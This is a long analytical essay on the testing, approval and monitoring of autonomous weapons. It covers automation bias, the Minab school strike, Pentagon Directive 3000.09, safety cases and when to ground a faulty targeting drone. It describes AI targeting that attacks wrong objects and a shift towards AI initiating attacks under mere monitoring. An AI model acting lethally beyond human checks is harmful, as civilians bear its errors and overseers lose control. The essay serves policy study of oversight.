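These catch rates assume that the operator examines each target. But people tend to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with advice from a computer that was very reliable but not perfect. When the computer failed to point out a problem, the students with its help missed the problem more often than those working alone. When its advice was wrong, they often followed it, even though other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it.

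In a larger experiment with a task closer to targeting, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, while those who knew nothing were slightly inclined to distrust it. The bias levelled off among people who knew a great deal. This suggests that a short introductory course could make operators more likely to over-rely on AI, though the participants were members of the public with no lives at stake.

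A better weapon can also make its operator less attentive. In the valley, the current drone proposes about 240 correct attacks for every wrong one. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images for an object miss it much more often when it rarely appears. An operator who catches 90% of errors in a test where half the proposals are wrong may therefore do much worse after weeks of mostly correct ones. Airport security services counter this by inserting fake images of weapons into luggage scans, and an army could similarly insert fake proposals to attack tractors. That would also show how many errors its operators were catching. The Patriot crews of 2003 had little practice in spotting false alarms.

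Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US government delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator who reflexively approves strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". The delegation also argued that automation can carry out human judgement. A commander who picks the valley and time window for a drone exercises judgement, but does so before anyone knows which objects the drone will meet, so that judgement cannot correct the drone if it misidentifies a particular harvester.

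### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. Iran Air Flight 655 had taken off seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's armed forces also used. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them.

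The US Navy's inquiry into the USS Vincennes's shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 found that the ship's combat system, Aegis, had worked as designed. The recorded data showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The inquiry attributed the error to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack, which distorted how they read the data. These findings count against citing the incident as a case of automation bias, as writers on autonomous weapons often do.

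The operator in the earlier calculation can only reduce the number of wrong attacks, because the drone has to propose each attack first, whereas the crew of the Vincennes could start one themselves. A rule against firing at any aircraft with a civilian code might have saved the airliner, but an enemy pilot who knew the rule could transmit the same code. The case therefore supports checks that use several kinds of data. It is also a reason not to assume that a person will correct the machine when the two disagree.

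### The school in Minab

The strike on the school in Minab took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the compound by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and markings for children's games.

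How the school became a target is less certain, because the explanation comes mainly from unnamed officials. In September 2026 Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, reported that Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, old imagery and too much reliance on AI. The main targeting database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. According to NDTV, some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the database. NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting staff had used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018, unless the military's images were older or much less clear.

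Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command expected Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to flag outdated or inconsistent information (Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, because staff may have relied on Maven for a check that it did not perform. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. The head of Central Command has said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. (The Vals study, in which AI models marked the same school, is no evidence about what caused the strike.)

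As of mid-October 2026, the Pentagon had released no report on the Iran school strike and said its investigation was ongoing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites officials who said the investigation had been all but complete for several months. The US government had not publicly accepted responsibility. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, though its report is not legally binding.

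If the officials' account is right, the error resembles those that look correct to the operator. A reviewer who checked the proposed target against the database would have found a match, because both relied on the same old entry. Reviewers also had little time to look more closely. The US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many teams worked in parallel and planners had presumably prepared some targets in advance, but officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time to finalise the list.

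Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Investigators reportedly blamed the strike in part on too much reliance on AI, but the new software could still help if it compares the database with an independent source, such as recent satellite images. It would add nothing if it only read the old entry again. Several targeting experts have suggested automated checks against public sites such as Google Maps, which would pass any discrepancy to a person.

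### AI that acts while people watch

The Pentagon did not announce the April 2026 revision of its targeting doctrine. According to the Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning a person initiates each action. It also describes a future move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

This change matters most when the operator is busy. A drone that needs approval waits and may lose its target, while one that is only monitored attacks unless someone stops it. Suppose one operator monitors 20 example drones on two-hour missions. Together they start 114 attacks, or almost one a minute, and each takes 30 seconds to check. If the attacks come at random times and go ahead at once when the operator is busy, about a third are never checked. An operator who catches 90% of the errors in the attacks they check would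 then reduce wrong attacks only about 2.6-fold, instead of the tenfold reduction possible if they checked every attack.

The doctrine warns the armed forces against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tools they use. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them.

When Bloomberg asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine is about the future. But the statement does not specify which decisions are critical. If choosing the valley counts as critical and approving each attack does not, the drone in the example already has a human in the loop.

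## Approving, fielding and monitoring the weapon

Before the example drone flies a real mission, someone has to decide that the evidence for it is good enough. American officials make that decision under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and reissued it in January 2023.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

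The directive requires verification and validation of the hardware and software, tests during development, and operational tests. Testers must look for behaviour that nobody anticipated and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. Prototypes used in operations must also go through these steps, because any operational use counts as fielding under the directive.

Together, these steps must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an adaptive enemy and is robust enough to minimise failures. The weapon must also finish each attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator. The directive ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so a drone that might hit a bus needs stronger evidence than one that might hit a buoy. Because the directive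 does not say how much confidence is sufficient, one official could accept 299 missions without a failure while another demanded 29,956, and both could claim to follow it.

The directive sets no failure rate. The closest it comes is to have the under secretary for research and engineering oversee research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". The thresholds are therefore a research goal, not a condition of approval. The directive also does not require the under secretary to publish them, so outsiders may never learn whether they exist.

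Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

At the first review, reviewers mostly examine plans, checking that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that a test plan exists, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. At the second, they examine results, including whether engineers have shown that they can correct unintended behaviour quickly. Read literally, the directive requires the tests to have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, but it does not specify what result the weapon must achieve.

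Some weapons need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The second group covers ship-defence guns such as the Phalanx. All these weapons must still be tested. The example drone needs senior approval because it hunts tanks instead of defending anything. Adding a mode in which an operator picks each target would not exempt it, because the directive also covers weapons that can switch between modes.

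A modified weapon needs both approvals again if it differs so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval. The difference can be in its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures. Moving the drone from an empty valley to farmland could therefore require a new review even if engineers changed none of its code. It is less clear whether retraining it to recognise another type of tank would require one. The programme's own staff will usually be the first to judge this, and they have an obvious reason to call the change minor. Engineers must test that critical safety features still work even after a minor change.

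The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the separate section on testing. It is hard to know how often officials have approved or rejected weapons, or waived the reviews, since a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

### An update due in September 2026

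President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September. No new version appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have issued one quietly, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April, so the 2023 text may no longer describe current policy.

The memorandum gives some idea of what an update should contain. The White House wants AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it requires a review of the directive every year. The memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. If the new directive used both terms this way, an examiner could ask for two failure rates. The drone in the earlier example, which wrongly attacked 1 in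 10,000 objects in the tested conditions and 1 in 10 outside them, would look reliable but not robust.

The memorandum also ordered standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days (by 3 October). Officials are to publish them only "where appropriate", so the methods too may stay secret.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande want the update to cover the software that assigns targets to a whole force of drones. This would close a gap, because a network could choose targets for hundreds of cheap drones that have no classifier of their own, and an examiner who tested only the drones would miss the part most likely to choose the wrong target.

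An update could also loosen the rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes another Pentagon order, which requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. According to the magazine, the order is a sign that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

### What the lawyers need to know

Lawyers must also review the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 also requires a legal review.

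A weapon is illegal under international law if nobody can direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC's commentary on the protocol gives the example of the German V-2 rocket of the Second World War, which could not be aimed precisely enough to hit a particular military target. The law sets no maximum error rate, and a weapon does not become illegal because it sometimes hits the wrong target.

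Lawyers assess a weapon in its normal or expected use, so they need a failure rate for that use. The claim that the example drone is "99% accurate" would hardly help them, because one in six of its attacks is wrong on farmland, compared with one in 96 among equal numbers of tanks and other vehicles. A lawyer might reasonably object to the first use and accept the second, or approve the drone only for places that civilians have left.

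They also need separate results for objects with special legal protection, because an average can hide them. Suppose the drone completes 29,956 encounters without a wrong attack, but only ten of them involve ambulances. The overall rate is then at most 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. For ambulances alone the bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

The test would not rule out that the drone attacks one in four of the ambulances it meets. Lowering that upper bound from 25% to 1% would take 299 independent encounters with ambulances, which testers could stage in a few weeks.

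An attack can still be illegal after lawyers have approved the weapon, so the commander has to decide, for each mission, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive and whether there is a feasible way to reduce it. The commander will struggle to do that without the test results behind the lawyers' conclusion.

### The British rules

Britain is bound by Article 36. Its main rulebook for military AI, JSP 936, dates from November 2024 and is broader than the US directive, covering AI across the armed forces, from weapons to office software. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, gives the British standard as "appropriate human oversight", whereas the American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment".

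The two phrases are similar, but the British government has gone further. In 2022 it said that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, and that people must be involved in a way that suits the context. It is unclear whether this policy would allow the example drone. A commander who chooses an empty valley and a two-hour window is certainly involved, but nobody checks the individual attacks.

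The two countries also divide responsibility differently. The Pentagon sends the most autonomous weapons to a few very senior officials for approval. Britain relies more on named officers within its military organisations, called Responsible AI Senior Officers, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on their work. An officer close to a project will know more about it than an under secretary, but may find it harder to stop. British policy requires AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable" but, like the American directive, sets no numerical standard for reliability.

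### A safety case for the example drone

British military engineers have long used safety cases. A safety case would be a good way to present what the three officials have to judge, though Directive 3000.09 doesn't require one by name.

A safety case for the drone might claim that, on two-hour missions in the evacuated valley, no more than 1 mission in 100 includes a wrong attack. The argument could look like this:

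| Step | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone wrongly attacks at most 1 in 200 other objects | 598 encounters without a wrong attack | The test objects resemble those in the valley, and encounters are independent | A local make of tractor that fools the classifier |
| It meets 2 other objects per mission | A month of aerial surveillance | The valley stays empty | Families return to their farms |
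| It releases weapons only where they will land inside the valley | A proof that the boundary check works | The position data are correct | A false satellite signal |
| The test results still apply | A record of the software version and the enemy's known tricks | Neither has changed in a way that matters | A retrained network or a new decoy |

The current drone would almost certainly fail the first step because it wrongly attacks 1 in 100 other objects. The stricter threshold described earlier lowers that rate to 1 in 1,000, but the drone would still have only a 55% chance of completing 598 encounters without a wrong attack. Its makers could instead choose in advance a test of about 950 encounters that allows one wrong attack, which the drone would pass about three times in four.

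The last column of the table is the most useful to an examiner because it gives specific things to look for. It also shows how doubts accumulate. Suppose the examiner sees a 5% chance that the first step is wrong, 10% for the second, and 5% for each of the other two. The chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%. Engineers who quote only the 95% confidence of their flight tests would leave out most of that doubt.

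People can also use a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. To guard against this, the Pentagon could assign a separate team to find flaws in the drone's safety case and reward it for finding them.

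### Fewer people to check the evidence

Approving and monitoring an autonomous weapon requires people with the time and knowledge to examine test results. Directive 3000.09 gives much of that work to the Pentagon's operational test office. The office sets standards for realistic tests and for collecting data after fielding, and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and to stop using contractors. He called many of its functions redundant and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

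Some duplication in the Pentagon's testing probably did exist. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) also wants weapons to reach troops faster. In December 2025, it made 13 recommendations for improving the Pentagon's testing, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). But the Pentagon's testing office lost half its staff as the number of autonomous weapons needing its attention was growing.

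The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 put further pressure on the examiners. It called for the newest commercial models to be available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and created a board that could waive requirements not set by law. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy and not a law, so the board could presumably waive parts of it. Flying 299 test missions of a weapon at ten a day would take all 30 days, even if the test range were available from the first day and there were no delays.

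For a review published on 14 October 2026, the GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, produced by the American public broadcaster NPR, reports that six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said the project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.

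The first figure is less worrying than it sounds, because finding risks shows that a team has at least looked for them, and teams that report none may not have started. Some of the projects were still at an early stage. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counts 378 uses of AI across the department as of February 2026, so ten projects are a small sample and may not be typical.

The findings about staff are stronger because they cover a whole office. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A council meant to help projects solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan, 29 were unfinished in April 2026. Directive 3000.09 requires the officials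 who approve an autonomous weapon with AI to confirm that its use will be consistent with that plan, which they cannot do very thoroughly while nearly half of its tasks are incomplete.

The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the principles are set out only in a memo, which doesn't have the force of a department instruction.

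### Counting delay as a risk

In a January speech, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He applied this reasoning to weapons that stop drones in September 2026, when he signed a memo telling commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a weapon, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports.

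Several of the memo's rules affect the evidence that examiners will see. According to the summary in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must reuse test data and approvals from comparable cases. They must give interim, conditional or time-limited approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish their work within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

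Much of this is sensible, because a second review of an identical gun at an identical base would probably find nothing new, and many of these weapons are exempt from senior review anyway. Cases that only look identical are more difficult. A gun that proved safe at a desert outpost may not be safe beside a civilian airport, even with the same software and task. Ten days may be plenty for lawyers who receive complete test results, but they would need to insist on results for protected objects before the ten days begin.

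The memo also changes officials' incentives by requiring anyone who refuses a request to sign an explanation and send it to a task force. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the corrected version of 5 November has officials record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The public summaries mention no similar record of the risk of approving a request. An official who doubts the evidence may find it easier to approve the weapon than to defend a refusal. The memo does state, however, that it does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety.

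Treating delay as a risk is reasonable if officials also estimate the risk of fielding the weapon untested. Suppose the commanders of the current example drone can start flying it over farmland today, or wait a month for 299 test missions. At ten missions a day, waiting would lose them 300 combat missions and about 1,425 correct attacks, but it would also prevent about 285 wrong ones. Commanders can estimate the number of correct attacks lost from their plans, but they can't estimate the number of wrong attacks prevented without testing the drone. If they skip the tests to avoid the delay, they have only a guess at the wrong attacks to weigh against the correct ones.

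### Combat performance as evidence

Supporters of faster fielding also argue that war is a better test than any trial. Owen West and Max Strasiser share this view. They lead Project Agincourt, which Hegseth launched in September 2026 to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command. In a letter of 19 October, they wrote that the Pentagon would decide which systems to expand and which to cut based on competitions, exercises and combat performance (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). They want commanders to prove the systems in combat instead of declaring them ready on paper.

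The Excalibur shell supports their case. It passed its trials in Arizona but within months was missing most of its targets in Ukraine. CSIS adds that Russia is already using fully autonomous drones and learning from every engagement, so a country that only deliberates falls behind. But the paper proposes experimenting in American exercises, with systematic evaluation after each mission, and does not suggest learning mainly from combat.

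Testers can reply that commanders who count only successes in combat will favour the wrong features. In a competition that counted destroyed tanks, the example drone with the looser threshold would beat the original version by 4%, and nobody would notice that it also made five times as many wrong attacks. West and Strasiser could avoid this by also scoring wrong attacks, but someone would have to find those attacks first.

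Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same thing as AI that works in operations. Testing also teaches operators what a system can't do, which soldiers would otherwise have to learn in battle.

Who runs the tests also matters. Congress created the operational test office in 1983 so that people outside the programmes that buy weapons would judge the results. Under the new arrangements, the task force that runs operational tests of autonomous systems would also handle training and deployment, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate bill would give a proposed command for robotic systems its own authority to run such tests. Staff who work beside the operators may learn faster and run more realistic trials, but they would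 also be judging weapons that their own organisation is under pressure to field. The new command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the secretary may delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

### Why wrong attacks go unnoticed

Once a weapon is in use, its owner has to find its failures to compare the real failure rate with the predicted one. Engineers know what every object on a test range is, but in combat the example drone may strike a tractor 30 kilometres behind enemy lines, where nobody on its own side will visit the wreck. The drone's camera may not help, because it recorded the same misleading picture that the classifier got wrong. If the drone misses a tank, it flies on and leaves even less evidence.

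Armed forces have overlooked errors even when people chose the targets. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first said it had stopped an Islamic State attack. Many reporters were working in the capital, and the Pentagon admitted the mistake only on 17 September, after journalists had investigated.

Across a whole campaign, a military can greatly undercount the strikes that kill civilians. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq for *The Uncounted* (2017). They found that about one in five of the American-led coalition's strikes had killed civilians, 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. The sites they visited may not represent the whole air war, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

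Unnoticed errors weaken the evidence from combat. If every wrong attack were discovered, 299 missions by the drone with none reported would support a claim that at most 1 mission in 100 is bad. If investigators discover only one bad mission in ten, the same record is compatible with a rate of 1 in 10, and the owners would need about 2,990 missions without a report to support the original claim.

### What to record and when to stop

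Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring regime to be set up before the weapon is fielded, to detect changes in its environment, data and use. The operational test office sets the standards for collecting the data. But KJZZ reports that three of the ten officials in the GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

The example drone should record every encounter, including those in which it holds fire, because calculating a failure rate requires a count of the objects it left alone. For each encounter, it should store the image, the score, the threshold, its position, the time and the software version. Without the version, nobody could tell whether an update had caused an error. A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 already requires software teams to record which AI models and major datasets they used to generate or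 test code, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* explains. A drone that destroys itself when it attacks must transmit its record first, which jamming may prevent.

Investigators could then pick attacks at random and identify each target from an independent source, such as satellite images or soldiers who later reach the place. The sample has to be random because soldiers are more likely to photograph a burnt-out tank than a burnt-out tractor. If the drone's failure rate has returned to 1 in 100 encounters with other objects, one attack in six over farmland is on the wrong object, and checking 17 attacks gives a 95% chance of finding at least one such mistake. If the drone meets its limit of 1 in 10,000, only about one attack in 500 is on the wrong object, and investigators would have to check about 1,500 attacks for the same chance of finding one. Sampling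 can therefore catch a serious deterioration within days, but it can't easily confirm that the drone still meets its requirement.

The data can also reveal signs of a problem before anyone finds a wreck. If the drone normally makes about six attacks per mission over farmland and suddenly makes ten, it may have met more tanks, or it may have misidentified a group of harvesters as tanks. An unusual number of scores near the threshold would also be a reason to investigate.

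Commanders should decide before fielding which events will ground the drone, since they will find it hard to be strict in the middle of a battle. Suppose they suspend it after a certain number of bad missions in every 100. The trigger can be too sensitive or not sensitive enough:

| Bad missions in 100 that ground the drone | Chance of grounding a drone that just meets the limit (1 in 100) | Chance of grounding one that is five times worse |
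|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 99% |
| 2 | 26% | 96% |
| 3 | 8% | 88% |
| 4 | 2% | 74% |

The table assumes that investigators discover every bad mission, and on that assumption a trigger of three looks like a fair compromise. If they discover only one in ten, a trigger of two grounds the worse drone about 9% of the time, and a trigger of one grounds it 39% of the time. When most errors go unnoticed, a single confirmed wrong attack is therefore a good reason to stop and investigate.

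An attack on a school or hospital should ground the drone regardless of the count, and so should an attack outside the permitted area, which the boundary check should have made impossible. The drone should also stop flying if its records stop arriving, or if an assumption in its safety case fails, for instance because families have returned to the valley. The directive's monitoring rules require monitoring to identify when changes call for more testing, but they do not require the weapon to stay on the ground until that testing is finished.

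## Whether remaining doubt argues against deployment

Even after tests, reviews and a careful choice of mission, the officials who approve the example drone will not know exactly how often it will attack the wrong thing in a war. Some critics of autonomous weapons treat this doubt as a reason not to deploy them. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody knows that the control software's failure rate in war is low.
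2. Its errors kill people, and nobody can undo them.
3. One fault can repeat across a whole fleet.
4. Whoever deploys a weapon must have grounds to believe that its risk is acceptable.
5. Nobody should therefore deploy the weapon until those grounds exist.

Showing that the weapon was reliable enough would answer this objection, but not the moral objections to letting a machine kill people, which apply even to a weapon that never makes a mistake.

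Whether the failure rate is unknown depends on the weapon and its use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and Its Applications* lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the risks of weapons that use AI for targeting, and the example drone would face this risk over new farmland. A gun that defends a ship against missiles on the open sea is probably an exception. The argument can therefore count against one mission but not against another that uses the same software.

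Few governments would reject outright the demand for grounds to trust an autonomous weapon before deploying it. The Pentagon's directive, for example, requires "sufficient confidence" in such a weapon before fielding. The dispute is over how much doubt is acceptable. It also seems fair to place the burden of proof on whoever deploys the weapon, since they can test it and the people it might hit by mistake cannot.

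### How a small doubt multiplies the expected harm

Suppose engineers have improved the example drone and are 90% sure that it now makes only 1 wrong attack in 10,000 encounters with other objects. They see a 10% chance that in war it will still make 1 in 100, like the current version. In 1,000 missions the drone has 95,000 such encounters, so it would make 9.5 wrong attacks at the lower rate and 950 at the higher one. The expected number is

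0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 950 ≈ 104.

An official who rounded "90% sure" up to "sure" would have planned for 9.5. The unlikely case contributes 92% of the total, and even a much smaller chance of it makes a difference:

| Chance that the rate is 1 in 100 | Expected wrong attacks in 1,000 missions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 |
| 1% | 19 |
| 10% | 104 |
| 50% | 480 |

The drone will make either about ten wrong attacks or about 950. The weighted average, 104, is the figure to use when comparing the drone with another weapon or with not attacking at all.

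A little testing can remove some doubt of this kind. If its encounters are independent, a drone with the higher rate has a 38% chance of flying one mission without a wrong attack, but only about 1 chance in 14,000 of flying ten in a row without one. The better drone would fly ten without one about 91% of the time. One day of successful test flights would therefore reduce the 10% chance that the drone has the higher rate to almost nothing.

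But the engineers may be unsure about something else, such as whether conditions on the test range match those in the war. If the drone fails only in deep snow or against a decoy that nobody has built yet, it will pass the test as easily as a reliable drone. Neither ten clean missions nor 10,000 would then reduce the engineers' 10% doubt. An official who hears that they are 90% sure should ask what they are still unsure about.

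### Whether a cautious start is enough

Every weapon can kill the wrong person irreversibly, so this fact alone does not single out autonomous ones. Commanders can also reverse the decision to deploy, even though they cannot reverse a death. Suppose they fly ten missions and then wait while investigators identify everything the drone hit. At the higher failure rate it would already have made about 9.5 wrong attacks, and they would ground it. The expected number for the whole campaign would fall from 104 to

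0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 9.5 = 9.5.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats deployment as all or nothing, but it assumes that investigators find the errors and that commanders wait for their report. If an army sends 100 drones on ten missions each before the report arrives, all 1,000 missions are over and the expected number of errors is 104 again. A shared fault does not by itself raise the average number of errors, but in a large fleet it leaves much less time to react.

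A cautious first deployment also makes the first people under the drone part of an experiment. They may reasonably object that a test range could have provided much of the same information.

### Scharre on accidents and shared failures

Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) examined fleet-wide failures in detail before most autonomous weapons existed. Scharre assumed that such a weapon would fight lawfully under most conditions, and asked how much damage a failing one could do before a person could stop it. That depends on its warhead, how many munitions it carries, how far and fast it can attack, and how long a person needs to intervene.

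He compared several weapons that home in on radars and imagined the same targeting error in each. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked, so it has little opportunity to find a wrong target. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search for more than two and a half hours, but it destroys itself in its one attack. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking the wrong radars until it ran out of missiles. If a person had to approve each attack, that person could stop the drone after the first mistake.

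Scharre also warned that a whole fleet could fail at once, as in the earlier example of 100 drones and one decoy. He accepted that an autonomous weapon could fail less often than one under human control and still be more dangerous, because a single failure might kill many friendly troops or escalate a crisis.

He also argued that such failures are inevitable over a long enough period. He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small faults in a complex system combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, moisture from a leaking seal shut down two cooling pumps. Somebody had left a valve in the backup system closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. A second valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed two hours and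 20 minutes to discover that the second valve was open.

Calling a failure "inevitable" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because any failure rate above zero will eventually produce one. Under the strictest limit in the earlier example, a 5% chance of any wrong attack in 1,000 missions, the drone would make a wrong attack on about one mission in 19,500, and an army might retire it long before it flew that many.

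Scharre's warning about estimates is harder to answer. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. Scharre also points out that a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces in each encounter may look safe, but a campaign with two million encounters would produce 200 such attacks.

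Some organisations run dangerous systems very safely. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to accidents and other non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, the year it introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE. Between then and Scharre's report, it lost only one more, which had not been certified under the programme. Scharre doubted that whole armed forces in many countries could match this discipline with autonomous weapons.

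He thought nobody could eliminate the risk, so he did not propose waiting for proof that the weapons were safe. He wanted the military need to be "quite high" and people to approve attacks wherever communications allowed it. Even a good test result would not fully answer his worry. An average of 1 wrong attack in 10,000 encounters could come from scattered errors or from a rare fault that makes every drone in the fleet fail at once. Limiting the number of drones in the air, or running different software in different units, would reduce the harm from such a fault even if the average stayed the same.

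### Cummings on generative AI

Mary Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, has called for an outright ban on a narrower class of systems. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), she argued that nobody should use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, to control or guide any weapon until engineers can predict when such models will hallucinate, or make things up.

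Cummings distinguishes four levels of reasoning. A drone needs skills to stay in the air and rules to stay inside its area, and conventional software handles both well. It needs knowledge when no rule fits the situation, and expertise when most of the important facts are missing. Her example of a case that requires expertise is a factory that the United States bombed in Iraq in 1991. A sign in English identified it as a baby milk plant, while American officials said it made biological weapons, and people still dispute who was right. She argues that generative models cannot reason reliably at the two higher levels, and that their hallucinations add uncertainty to situations that are already too uncertain.

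Cummings's best evidence comes from driverless cars, which use related technology. False detections, which make a car brake for something that isn't there and get hit from behind, have caused about twice as many crashes as missed objects. She found that possible false detections were by far the largest category of self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 (Cummings, 2026). The same kind of error in an autonomous weapon would make it attack a tank that isn't there.

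She does not think human supervisors would solve the problem. A model that raises many false alarms would overload them, and under time pressure they would start to accept its recommendations without checking them. She also notes that drones went through about 30 years of military development before their first deployment, while generative AI had none.

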